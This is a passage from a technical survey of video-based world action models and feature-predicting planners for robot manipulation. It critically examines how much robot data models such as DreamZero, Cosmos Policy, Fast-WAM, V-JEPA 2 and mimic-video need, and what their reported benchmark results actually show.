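The last step prevents errors from building up from one clip to the next, as they do in long generated videos. Suppose the generated video shows a drawer opening, but the real gripper slips off the handle. The next prediction starts from a real image of the closed drawer, so the policy can try again. This step can't correct a mistake within the chunk the robot is already carrying out.

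Cosmos Policy also predicts actions and future observations together, but adds no new parts to the backbone at all. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, turns everything that isn't an image into an extra latent frame, so that the model treats it as more video. For an arm with one wrist camera and two fixed cameras, the sequence has eleven latent frames:

| Latent frames | Content |
|---|---|
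| 1 | Blank placeholder, needed by the autoencoder |
| 2 | Current readings from the robot's joints or hand |
| 3–5 | Current images from the three cameras |
| 6 | Action chunk |
| 7 | Predicted robot readings after the chunk |
| 8–10 | Predicted images from the three cameras after the chunk |
| 11 | Value, an estimate of how likely the task is to end well |

The method makes a frame out of actions by rescaling them to lie between −1 and 1 and repeating them until the frame is full. A chunk for NVIDIA's two-armed test robot holds 50 steps of 14 joint positions, or 700 numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would give a latent frame of 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers, enough for nearly eighteen copies of the chunk. This repetition is wasteful, but it lets the backbone's existing training method handle actions. *Action Images* (2026) goes further and draws the actions as pictures. It argues that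 separate action modules such as DreamZero's leave much of the backbone's knowledge unused.

Cosmos Policy predicts how the scene will look at the end of the action chunk, two seconds later on that robot, and skips everything in between. It can also propose several action chunks, predict the outcome of each, and use its value frame to choose the one with the highest predicted value.

This failed at first on a task that involved opening a ziploc bag. The model had learned from successful demonstrations, so it didn't predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider. The robot's own arms often hid the slider from the cameras, and a difference of a millimetre could decide the outcome. NVIDIA needed 648 recordings of policies attempting the test tasks, failures included, before the predictions were good enough to help. This design also has no separate place to set a limit on force. The survey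 *From Video to Control* (2026) points out that contact and safety constraints stay hidden inside the sequence of latents unless engineers add other checks.

### Training on video but generating none

Fast-WAM, which Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, introduced, uses the video model only to make sense of the current image. It joins a 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 backbone to an action network with 1 billion parameters. During training, the combined model receives the current frame, noisy future frames and noisy actions, and learns to remove the noise from both. Its loss adds the two errors together:

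L = L_actions + λ L_video

where λ sets how much the video counts.

So far this resembles DreamZero, but Fast-WAM restricts which tokens can draw on which others. Future frames and actions can both use the current frame, but actions can't use the future frames. The two tasks therefore share only the network's processing of the current frame, which has to be useful for predicting both. The future frames are unnecessary at run time, so the backbone processes the current frame once and the action network turns the result into 32 actions.

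Fast-WAM takes an image and an instruction and outputs actions, as a VLA does. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) notes that policies built on a video model's internal features give up the visual plan that a generated video provides. An engineer can watch DreamZero's video to find out whether the robot misunderstood the task or misjudged the movement, but Fast-WAM provides no video to check. It also can't condition its actions on a particular future, which matters in unfamiliar situations.

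### Why action data might go further

A WAM might need less data because pretraining supplies much of the video term in DreamZero's equation. The action labels then mainly have to teach inverse dynamics, which changes much less from task to task. For example, raising the left forearm by ten degrees takes about the same joint movement whether the hand holds a towel or a banana.

NVIDIA gives the example of untying a shoelace. If a VLA's robot data never included this task, the model may recognise the shoelace but has no example of the motion to learn from. Plenty of web videos show people untying shoelaces, though, so a WAM may be able to generate a video of its grippers pulling the loops apart. Inverse dynamics learned from folding shirts and wiping tables could then turn that video into joint movements. Ideally, the amount of action data needed would depend on the robot's body and very little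 on the number of tasks.

This would also explain why NVIDIA prefers varied recordings to repeated ones. An hour of assorted chores shows many more new connections between the robot's movements and the picture than the fiftieth demonstration of the same fold.

The video part also needs some robot-specific data. Web video contains few AgiBot robots, and NVIDIA acknowledges that DreamZero still has to learn how its own robot looks when it moves. This training doesn't require action labels, but it does require footage of the robot, and someone usually has to operate the robot to record it.

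NVIDIA trained a copy of Cosmos Policy from random weights, for the same number of steps, to measure what pretraining contributes. The copy's average success in simulation was 3.9 percentage points lower. On a real shirt-folding task with only 15 demonstrations, it scored 80.8, compared with 99.5 for the pretrained model, and it moved so jerkily that NVIDIA stopped testing it for fear of damaging the robot. Pretraining clearly helped, but the copy's score also shows that a task with 15 demonstrations can be fairly easy to learn without it, so success with few demonstrations doesn't prove that a model has a good physics prior.

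The other part of the argument is that video supplies many more training targets than actions do. A full DreamZero sequence has four chunks of two latent frames, or eight frames in total. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of tokens per frame, but an image of 640 by 400 pixels would make 40 × 25 = 1,000, for a total of about 8,000. The same sequence has 4 × 48 = 192 action steps, so there are roughly forty video tokens for every action, and the network can learn from its error on each one. The ratio rises to about 83 to 1 if we count the individual values, since 8,000 tokens of 64 numbers make 512,000 and 192 actions of 32 numbers make 6,144.

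Most of the video tokens describe things like the wall and the tabletop, which barely change over six seconds. A pretrained model already predicts these well, so they produce little error for it to learn from. Other tokens are hard to predict but irrelevant to the actions, such as a reflection moving across a steel bowl. The model therefore does not learn forty times as much about actions from the sequence.

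Video tokens, however many there are, also cannot replace the action labels that connect a movement to a robot's own controls. Two identical arms could have opposite controls, so that a positive command bends the elbow of one and a negative command bends the elbow of the other. Videos of the two arms doing the same task would be the same. Video targets can still give the network a better description of where the arm is and how it moves, which may reduce the number of labels it needs to learn the controls.

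The 192 actions are also redundant, because an arm moves smoothly and a few numbers might describe most of a 1.6-second path. Both counts overstate the information in the sequence, and neither measures how many demonstrations a robot needs.

### What the video leaves out

Inverse dynamics is easy only if the video determines the action. Force is the clearest case where it doesn't. Suppose a gripper holds a rigid block 30 millimetres wide. Commands to close to 29 millimetres and to 20 give the same picture, because the block stops the fingers in both cases, but the second command squeezes much harder. The difference matters with a soft object such as a ripe peach. A policy can learn a typical squeeze from the logged commands, but the generated video doesn't help it choose how hard to squeeze. Li and colleagues leave touch, force and sound to future work, and NVIDIA suggests that later WAMs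 could predict touch or force as well as video.

Cameras also miss parts of the robot. A seven-joint arm can often hold its hand in the same place with its elbow in any of several positions, and the elbow may be out of shot or behind something. DreamZero and Cosmos Policy therefore take in joint readings, and LingBot-VA takes in the history of actions. The policy can use these inputs to work out where the hidden joints are now, but it has to learn from the action data where they should go.

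*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* predicts that robots with more joints will need more data, because the number of possible joint positions grows so quickly. With five positions per joint, seven joints have about 78,000 combinations and fourteen have about 6 billion. A network doesn't need training on every combination, since bending an elbow changes the picture in much the same way whatever the fingers do. But fingers hide one another, and a hand with many joints has far more ways to produce nearly the same image than a two-fingered gripper. NVIDIA adapted DreamZero from one two-armed robot with simple grippers to another, so its experiment doesn't test whether more joints require more data. The paper also suggests that complicated hands could have an advantage, because the more a robot resembles a person, the more it might learn from videos of people.

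Errors in the generated video are a more immediate problem. NVIDIA reports that most of DreamZero's failures came from the video, and that the robot faithfully carried out whatever the video showed. A version with a 5-billion-parameter backbone generated false details more often, which led to wrong movements. This suggests that DreamZero learned inverse dynamics well from the action data it had, which supports one half of the data-saving argument. The other half looks weaker, because video prediction, which the model was supposed to inherit from web video, was the part that failed most. Adding action labels wouldn't fix that, although a better backbone or more varied video of the robot might.

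### Training on video or generating it at run time

If bad videos cause most of the failures, a robot might do better without generating them. Yuan and colleagues tested whether WAMs benefit from learning to predict video or from generating it while the robot runs. They built four versions of one policy, kept the backbone and training recipe the same as far as the designs allowed, and compared them on RoboTwin and on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks for a single arm.

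| Version | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: trains on video, generates none | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating a future at run time made almost no difference, and neither did the choice between generating video first and generating video and actions together. Removing video prediction from training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. On a real towel-folding task, the version trained without it succeeded only 10% of the time. All four versions started from the same pretrained weights, so a lack of web video doesn't explain the drop. The experiment can't show whether the extra targets helped the network learn something useful about the robot's scenes or stopped the action training from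 overwriting what it had learned in pretraining.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the real-world evidence for this result limited, and towel folding was the only real-world task. A more serious limitation is that the simulated tests closely resembled the training data. RoboTwin training used 27,500 demonstrations, most of which included random changes to the scenes. A policy trained so heavily on similar scenes may gain little from predicting the future.

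*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with harder tests. It kept Fast-WAM's backbone and training settings and changed only whether action prediction could use the future frames.

| Test on LIBERO tasks | Actions use the generated future | Actions use only the current frame |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, objects and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
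| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, video without action labels | 69.90% | 5.90% |

In familiar conditions, the two versions were nearly equal, as Yuan and colleagues had found. With 10 demonstrations per task, the version that used the predicted future lost less than a point, while the other lost more than eight. This supports the claim that WAMs save data and suggests that part of the saving depends on keeping the predicted future available at run time.

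The last row is the most direct test of DreamZero's equation. The researchers trained the model on video and actions for three groups of tasks, but only on video for a fourth group. This should be enough if a model can learn what should happen from video and inverse dynamics from action data, and it mostly was for the version that used the predicted future. Fast-WAM's design could hardly use the new video because it has no way to turn a predicted future into actions.

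The practical saving is smaller than 69.90% might suggest, because anyone who films the same robot doing a new task can usually log its actions at the same time with little extra effort. Video without action labels saves more effort when it shows people or other robots, but learning from that video is a harder test. The result for new tasks with no data was only 6.25%, so web pretraining and training on other tasks did little for tasks the model had never seen in any form, at least with this backbone and this amount of robot data.

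Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found a much larger gap when they trained on DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm recordings, and tested in unfamiliar places. A policy that generated the future before inferring the actions succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials and 80.0% of trials on a real robot. A Fast-WAM-style policy succeeded in 9.2% and 13.3%. It often picked up the wrong object or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp. Each figure covers only three tasks, with 20 trials per task on the real robot, and the researchers implemented the Fast-WAM-style policy themselves. The gap on altered versions of LIBERO was only 3 to 7 points, so the low scores on DROID may be partly due to that particular setup. But Zhou and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, and *GlanceWAM* (2026) also reports a gain of 7.8% from predicting the future at run time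 in simulated kitchens.

This doesn't mean that the robot needs a finished video. Zhou and colleagues took a model trained to use future frames and ran its video half only once, while those frames were still pure noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the Fast-WAM design by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test. Nine more passes, which turned the noise into clean frames, added at most 1.8 points.

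Pure noise contains no information about the scene, so to predict the velocity from it, the video network has to estimate the average future that fits the current image and the instruction. The action network can read that estimate from the video network's internal results before the video network generates a picture.

An average is useful when the possible futures are similar, as they probably are in LIBERO, but less useful when a robot could pass a bottle on either side, because the average path goes through the bottle. This may be why Kapoor and colleagues found that a single pass from random noise fitted the varied DROID data poorly. The future that a random noise sample represents also may not match the one that the demonstrator's actions produced.

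Their solution, iWAM, works backwards from each real recording to the noise that would have generated it, and trains the action network on a single pass from that noise. It also trains the video network to go from noise to clean video in one step, so that a single pass points to a specific future instead of an average of possible futures. On the robot, iWAM starts from random noise and still needs only one pass. It succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials. A version with a simpler action network succeeded in 85.0% of real trials, about the same as the policy that generated the whole future first.

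## Planning with predictions in a compressed space

iWAM acts on a prediction that it never turns into a picture, but its backbone still learned by generating video. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, leaves picture-making out of the training as well. The model predicts features, the lists of numbers with which a network describes each patch of a frame. The latents of Cosmos or Wan have to keep enough detail for the autoencoder to rebuild the picture. Features don't, so they can omit details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field.

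Such a model can control a robot without a network that outputs actions. A planner gives the model many possible movements, and the model predicts the features that would result from each. The robot then makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to a goal.

### How V-JEPA 2 learns

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known example, which they trained at Meta in two stages. The first stage used over a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no action labels. It hides parts of each clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into features, and a second, the predictor, has to fill in the features of the hidden ones. Training minimises

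L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the complete clip, and m marks the positions of the hidden patches. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and target features, over the hidden patches only. The targets come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's weights.

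This loss has a useless solution in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, making prediction trivial. To avoid it, training adjusts only E and P, not the targets, to bring the prediction closer to the targets, and the averaged copy changes slowly.

After this stage the model can fill in gaps in a video, but it has no input for a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on just under 62 hours of DROID recordings of a Franka arm. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The predictor uses the features of the frames so far, the state of the hand and the next movement to predict the features of the frame a quarter of a second later. In part of the training, it predicts two frames ahead from its own output, to limit the build-up of errors.

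The researchers call these 62 hours "unlabeled" because the training ignores which task the operator was doing and whether the attempt succeeded. But the training does use the logged position of the hand and gripper, and it treats the change from one frame to the next as the action, so the recordings belong to the action-labelled layer.

The features describe less detail than the original frame, but they contain more numbers. A frame of 256 × 256 pixels has about 197,000 colour values, while its features form a 16 × 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 in all. Prediction takes less computation because a fairly small network predicts the next grid in one pass, while a video generator usually needs many passes of a large network.

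### Searching for the next movement

The robot gets its task as a goal image, such as a photograph of the gripper holding a cup. The encoder turns this image into features, z_g. For a candidate sequence of actions a₁ to a_T, the planner computes the score

D(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z stands for the features of the current frame and s for the current state of the hand. P is now the action-conditioned predictor, run T times with its output fed back in. A low score means that the predicted outcome resembles the goal image.

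The planner searches for actions with a low score using the cross-entropy method, which samples actions at random, keeps the few with the lowest scores, and samples again around those. In a made-up example, the gripper should move 5 centimetres to the right, the score equals the error in centimetres, and the planner can use only the scores to find that move.

| Round | Movements tried (cm to the right) | Scores | Best two | Their average |
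|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, −2, 0, 1, 4, 7 | 11, 7, 5, 4, 1, 2 | 4 and 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.4, 4.6, 5.2, 5.9, 6.8, 7.3 | 1.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9, 1.8, 2.3 | 4.6 and 5.2 | 4.9 |

The first round samples around zero, and the second samples around 5.5, with a spread of 1.5 to match the two samples kept from the first. If the search stopped after the second round, the robot would move 4.9 centimetres, take a new picture and start again.

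V-JEPA 2-AC searches over seven numbers at once: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. In one test, the planner tried 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds and looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. Each action took 16 seconds to compute.

### Results on real arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. They used a single uncalibrated camera and ran ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared the model with Octo, a 2024 VLA that also accepts goal images.

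| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The box was hard to grasp because the fingers had to open wide enough to fit around it. These rates are rough, though. With the box, the model succeeded in only 25% of grasping trials but 65% of pick-and-place trials, which also require a grasp.

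Octo was pretrained on more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on all of DROID. V-JEPA 2-AC did better with far less robot data, about 23,000 recordings from DROID. This supports video pretraining, but the comparison is with only one early VLA, so it is weak evidence of how V-JEPA 2-AC would compare with current ones.

The other comparison used the same kind of search with an early 7-billion-parameter Cosmos video generator, also fine-tuned on DROID. Planning took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates. The robot reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, the same box-grasping rate as with V-JEPA 2-AC in that laboratory, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Because the two planners tried such different numbers of candidates, the test is stronger evidence that searching with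 a video generator is slow than that predicting features works better.

### What "no task-specific data" means

According to Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2*, engineers can train the model "without extensive robot data or task-specific demonstrations". The claim about demonstrations is literally true of these tests, since the researchers collected no training data from either laboratory's robot. The model trained on over a million hours of general video and 62 hours of action-labelled data. But those 62 hours show the same make of arm as in the tests, with a two-finger gripper, working at a table. The owner of a different arm would probably have to record new action-labelled data.

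The goal images also contain information about the task. Pick-and-place needed three of them, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards the first for four actions, the second for ten and the third for four. Someone has to move the arm into those positions to photograph them, so the images are something like a three-frame demonstration. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm's movements will go.

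Later versions improved both the features and the planning. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones, which made the features more precise about where things are. It reports a 20% improvement in grasping success on real Franka arms. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) then trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. Its robots plan towards a single image of the finished task, and success on a real Franka arm rose with model size. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

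RoboJEPA doesn't need the intermediate photographs, but it trained on 6,692 hours of action-labelled data from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC. Its predictor is also bigger, which may account for part of the improvement, so it's unclear how much of that data was needed.

### How far ahead a planner can aim

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, investigated why planners depend so much on nearby goals. They trained predictors on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and 2.1, for Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer. At points in expert demonstrations, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. A sequence scored well if its predicted features were close to those of a later frame in the demonstration.

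With five-step predictions, the models reliably ranked the expert's actions above the alternatives only when the target frame was five to ten steps away, but the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. The released V-JEPA 2-AC also did worse with more distant targets on recordings of a WidowX, an arm it had not trained on. It ranked the recorded actions above the alternatives when the target was one step away but did little better than chance at ten steps.

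This limit comes from scoring a short plan by its distance to a remote goal, so better prediction wouldn't remove it. A gripper may have to go round a handle before it can pull, which at first takes it further from the goal, and good and bad plans can end up about equally far away after only five steps. A predictor 81 times larger had the same range. When the researchers replaced the model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away.

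Given only an image of the finished task, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes. Predicting thirty steps ahead raised this to 47% with the same amount of computation. Subgoals five steps ahead raised it to 76%, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode. Longer predictions may help explain why RoboJEPA can work with one goal image, since Zholus and colleagues lengthened them for harder tasks. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes scoring plans with the same loss used to train the model.

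### Choosing among a VLA's proposals

A planner working alone wastes most of its search on movements irrelevant to the task, but a VLA can propose a few sensible ones. Alrasheed and colleagues fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's VLA, π0, on 939 simulated demonstrations and had it propose eight action sequences at a time. The world model predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the first step of the best sequence before choosing again.

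| Simulated tasks | VLA alone | VLA with world model choosing | World-model planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen main tasks | 65% | 77% | 76% |
| Four variants of trained tasks | 25% | 49% | 99% |
| Four tasks with new objects or motions | 2.5% | 6.2% | 10% |

Both methods with a world model received subgoals from an expert's run of the same episode, and the VLA alone did not. On a real robot, somebody would have to demonstrate the task with the objects in those exact positions, or another system would have to supply the subgoals. The learned predictions mattered, because an untrained predictor with the same subgoals and proposals did worse than the VLA alone. But the 12-point gain doesn't show that a world model can replace the demonstrations the VLA would need to improve by the same amount.

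The results on new tasks suggest where more data is still needed. The models had trained on opening a tap, and one of the variants was closing it. A world model can apparently extend existing data to a change of that size. For hammering or putting a ball through a hoop, the VLA rarely proposed anything useful, so the world model had little to choose from. The planner, which could search for its own actions and was given expert subgoals, also failed nine times in ten. Its encoder had learned from large amounts of ordinary video, but its predictor had learned the effects of the robot's actions from only thirteen tasks. A new skill therefore probably requires more action-labelled data for the predictor as well as demonstrations for the VLA.

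### Adding feature prediction to a VLA

Feature prediction can also help train a VLA that does no planning. In *VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL takes in the current images and an instruction, and produces tokens meant to summarise how the scene is about to change. A predictor uses these tokens and V-JEPA 2 features of the video so far to predict the features of the next frames. The VLA itself never receives the future frames, so it can't copy them into the tokens.

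As in Fast-WAM, training on robot recordings adds a weighted prediction error to the action error, and the robot doesn't use the predictor at run time. Human video has no action labels, so the system learns from it only by predicting features. The version in Hugging Face's robotics library, documented in *VLA-JEPA*, uses a default weight of 0.1. Hugging Face says users can switch off feature prediction during fine-tuning and still get good action performance.

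Sun and colleagues pretrained VLA-JEPA on 220,000 human videos and 76,000 DROID recordings. They then fine-tuned VLA-JEPA, π0 and π0's successor, π0.5, on the same 100 demonstrations of three pick-and-place tasks with a real Franka arm. VLA-JEPA did best on the trained tasks and when the researchers rearranged the objects, but π0.5 did best on new tasks. Each task had only ten trials. VLA-JEPA tended to pick up the wrong object, while π0.5 more often found the right one but moved the arm outside its safety limits.

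Leaving out the human videos lowered success from 79.5% to 62.9% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the cameras, lighting and layout of the LIBERO tasks. It changed success by only about one point on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, and raised it from 65.2% to 78.4% on a simulated Google robot. Sun and colleagues conclude that human video makes existing skills more robust but doesn't teach new ones. For example, VLA-JEPA reopened the gripper and tried again after a missed grasp, while the other two models did not. Both versions predicted features on the robot data, so this comparison measures the value of the extra video more than that of feature prediction.

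VLA-JEPA's real-robot test used about 33 demonstrations per task, after pretraining on tens of thousands of recordings from the same make of arm. People often repeat that the model needs only 13 trajectories (recorded attempts at a task), but this is an anecdote, since neither Sun and colleagues nor Hugging Face report a controlled test with that number.

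## How much robot data adapted world models have needed

NVIDIA adapted DreamZero, a policy that generates video and actions together, to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. The model had already trained on about 500 hours of recordings from a different robot, and most of NVIDIA's measurements concern the results of that earlier training.

### What DreamZero learned from 500 hours

Operators recorded the 500 hours by remotely controlling an AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms and simple grippers. They worked in 22 places, including homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. Each day they chose chores from a printed sheet and did three in a row. A chore came off the sheet once it had 50 episodes, so the operators had to keep inventing new ones. They recorded about 7,200 episodes, averaging 4.4 minutes and 42 small steps each, or roughly 300,000 steps in total. At forty hours a week,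 the 500 hours would take one operator about three months, not counting setup.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* compares DreamZero with two versions each of two VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. One version started from the published weights, already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from various robots. The other started from a vision-language model with no robot training. NVIDIA then trained every version on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero, with the same batch size and number of steps.

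The tests took place in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. NVIDIA counts a task as seen if the recordings include the same motion with the same type of object. If the recordings show someone folding a red shirt, folding a black shirt is a seen task, but folding socks is not. The score, called task progress, is the average share of a task that the robot completes across all attempts.

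| Test | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, ten seen tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, ten unseen tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, twenty unseen tasks | 49% | 33% |

On the AgiBot, DreamZero got more than twice as far through its tasks as the best VLA. The VLAs without robot pretraining scored close to zero, even on easy tasks such as putting fruit on a plate. They sometimes reached towards the right object but couldn't pick it up. Starting from a video generator helped a lot with this robot and these recordings.

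For the Franka arm, NVIDIA trained a separate DreamZero on DROID alone, choosing it as one of the most varied public robot datasets. NVIDIA also gives success rates for this arm, which are much lower than the progress scores. Each model made two attempts at each of twenty unseen tasks. DreamZero completed nine of its forty attempts (22.5%), GR00T five (12.5%) and π0.5 three (7.5%).

The AgiBot figures are progress scores, so DreamZero's 39.5% is the average share of each unseen task it completed, not the share of tasks it finished. It scored 85.7% on taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% on shaking hands, but averaged about 31% on the other eight tasks. Partial credit also helps the VLAs. NVIDIA observed that they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction, which counts as some progress on many tasks. NVIDIA also set the tasks and scored the attempts itself,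 and scoring partial progress on a task like "paint with the brush" takes some judgement.

The choice of data probably favoured DreamZero as well. NVIDIA collected varied recordings because it expected a model that predicts video to learn well from them and a VLA to learn badly. Somebody planning to use a VLA would more likely record the same tasks many times. NVIDIA didn't report how the VLAs would have done with 500 hours of such repeated recordings.

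NVIDIA collected data to post-train DreamZero on three tasks: 12 hours for packing fruit into a bag, 33 for folding shirts and 40 for clearing a table. Over ten attempts per task for each policy, DreamZero did much better than the pretrained VLAs at packing fruit and about the same at the other two tasks. Matching the VLAs is a respectable result because they had the advantage of thousands of hours of data from other robots, but it doesn't suggest that DreamZero needs less shirt-folding data than a good VLA does.

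### Twelve minutes of video and a new robot

NVIDIA next tried to improve DreamZero on the unseen tasks without recording more AgiBot actions. It left out pulling a cart and recorded the other nine tasks eight times each, in two ways. This produced 12 minutes of first-person video of people doing the tasks and 20 minutes of video of a YAM, another two-armed robot with simple grippers, doing them. DreamZero learned from these clips only by predicting video, while it continued to learn both video and actions from the old AgiBot recordings.

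Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human video and to 55.4% with the YAM video. Zhou and colleagues had found in simulation that a policy can learn new tasks from unlabelled video of the same robot. This test is harder because the videos show a different body. The human result is especially interesting because anybody with a head-mounted camera can record such clips.

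The evidence is still thin. The three averages have standard errors of between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance could account for much of the 16- and 17-point gains. NVIDIA compared the new models with the original DreamZero, not with a version trained for another 10,000 steps on the old recordings alone. The clips also show the same tasks as the test, so they are target data even though they contain no action data. The experiment suggests that a robot can get better at ironing by learning from about 80 seconds of video of people ironing, but it doesn't show that 12 minutes of human video improves a robot's skills in general.

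To adapt DreamZero to the YAM with 30 minutes of data, NVIDIA took the version already trained on AgiBot data and post-trained it on 55 YAM recordings, with actions. These covered 11 tasks, with five recordings per task at about half a minute each. The adapted policy followed instructions to pick up and place various objects, including some that weren't in the recordings, such as pumpkins, teddy bears and paper bags. The robot's movements also closely matched the video the model generated.

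NVIDIA reports no success rate for this test, so we can't tell how reliably the robot placed the teddy bear. It also doesn't compare the policy with any other. A VLA trained on the same 55 recordings might have done as well, and so might a DreamZero that had skipped the AgiBot training. Testing DreamZero without that training would matter more for estimating data needs, because the AgiBot recordings total 500 hours, a thousand times the 30 minutes in the 55 recordings.

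NVIDIA suggests that the similarity between the two robots may explain part of the result. Both have two arms that end in parallel grippers, so a YAM closing its gripper on a bag looks much like an AgiBot doing so. DreamZero mainly had to learn how the YAM's joints correspond to a familiar kind of movement. A robot with five-fingered hands, or a single arm mounted on a ceiling, would be a harder test. The result is promising, but it supports the first of the three claims, that a little data is enough, only for closely related robots.

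### Variety and model size

To test whether the variety in the 500 hours mattered, NVIDIA also trained one DreamZero model on varied recordings and another on 500 hours that covered only 70 tasks, with many near-identical repetitions. Both training runs were shorter than the full model's, using an eighth as many samples. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the model trained on varied data reached 50% progress, compared with 33% for the one trained on repetitive data.

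This fits NVIDIA's argument that a model learns inverse dynamics best from varied recordings. It also means that a figure in hours is incomplete without a description of how varied the data is. Half an hour of data covering eleven tasks may be more useful than two hours covering one, at least for a policy that has to handle new objects.

The size of the video backbone made a bigger difference. Trained on the same varied recordings, a 14-billion-parameter DreamZero scored 50%, while the more error-prone 5-billion version scored 21%. NVIDIA's VLAs of the same two sizes both scored 0%, with the robot often hovering near an object without touching it. So a bigger model can partly replace more robot data, but only if the extra capacity comes with a better video generator.

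### From fifty demonstrations down to one

Unlike these experiments, *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of data while holding everything else fixed. It does so on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in most papers in this field. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks for a Franka robot arm at a table, with 50 demonstrations per task. One group varies the positions of objects, another the objects themselves and a third the goal. The fourth, LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks. Researchers usually train and test policies in the same simulated scenes, so a high score shows that a policy has learned these tasks, but not that it would work in different scenes.

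mimic-video takes a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos video generator, fine-tunes it on video of the robot, freezes it, and then trains a small network to turn the generator's internal results into actions. On the first three LIBERO groups, the success rate depended on the number of demonstrations as follows:

- With all 50 demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded 93.9% of the time.
- With 10% of the data, or about five demonstrations per task, it matched the best result of a comparable VLA, which was around 86%.
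- With a single demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time.

The claim that mimic-video is ten times more sample-efficient than VLAs comes from the second of these results. The comparison is fairly careful, because both policies used the same kind of action network and the same robot data. But Pai and colleagues built the VLA themselves. Their "π0.5-style" model copies much of the design of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 without that model's pretraining on robot and web data. With all the demonstrations, it succeeded 85.9% of the time, while the best published model in the same comparison, which did have robot pretraining, reached 96.9%. The experiment isolates the benefit of a video backbone well, but it doesn't show that mimic-video needs a tenth of the data that the real π0.5 would.

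The tenfold saving also applies only to the demonstrations that train the action network. The video generator was separately fine-tuned on LIBERO footage, and the comparison doesn't reduce that footage along with the demonstrations. Somebody with only one demonstration of each task would also have only one video of each task for fine-tuning the generator.

This VLA succeeded on most LIBERO attempts even though, like the VLAs that scored close to zero in NVIDIA's tests, it had no robot pretraining. VLAs without robot pretraining therefore don't generally score near zero. The low scores in NVIDIA's tests probably reflect the difficulty of learning from very varied recordings and then working in unfamiliar places.

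Another experiment by Pai and colleagues helps explain why so few demonstrations can be enough. They gave the action network real video of a successful attempt in place of the generator's prediction of the future. The policy then succeeded nearly every time, whether or not the generator had trained on robot video. It did worse with the generator's predictions, but fine-tuning the generator on robot video improved its performance. The action network had evidently learned to turn video into actions, and the remaining errors came from the generator's predictions, as most of DreamZero's errors came from its video predictions.

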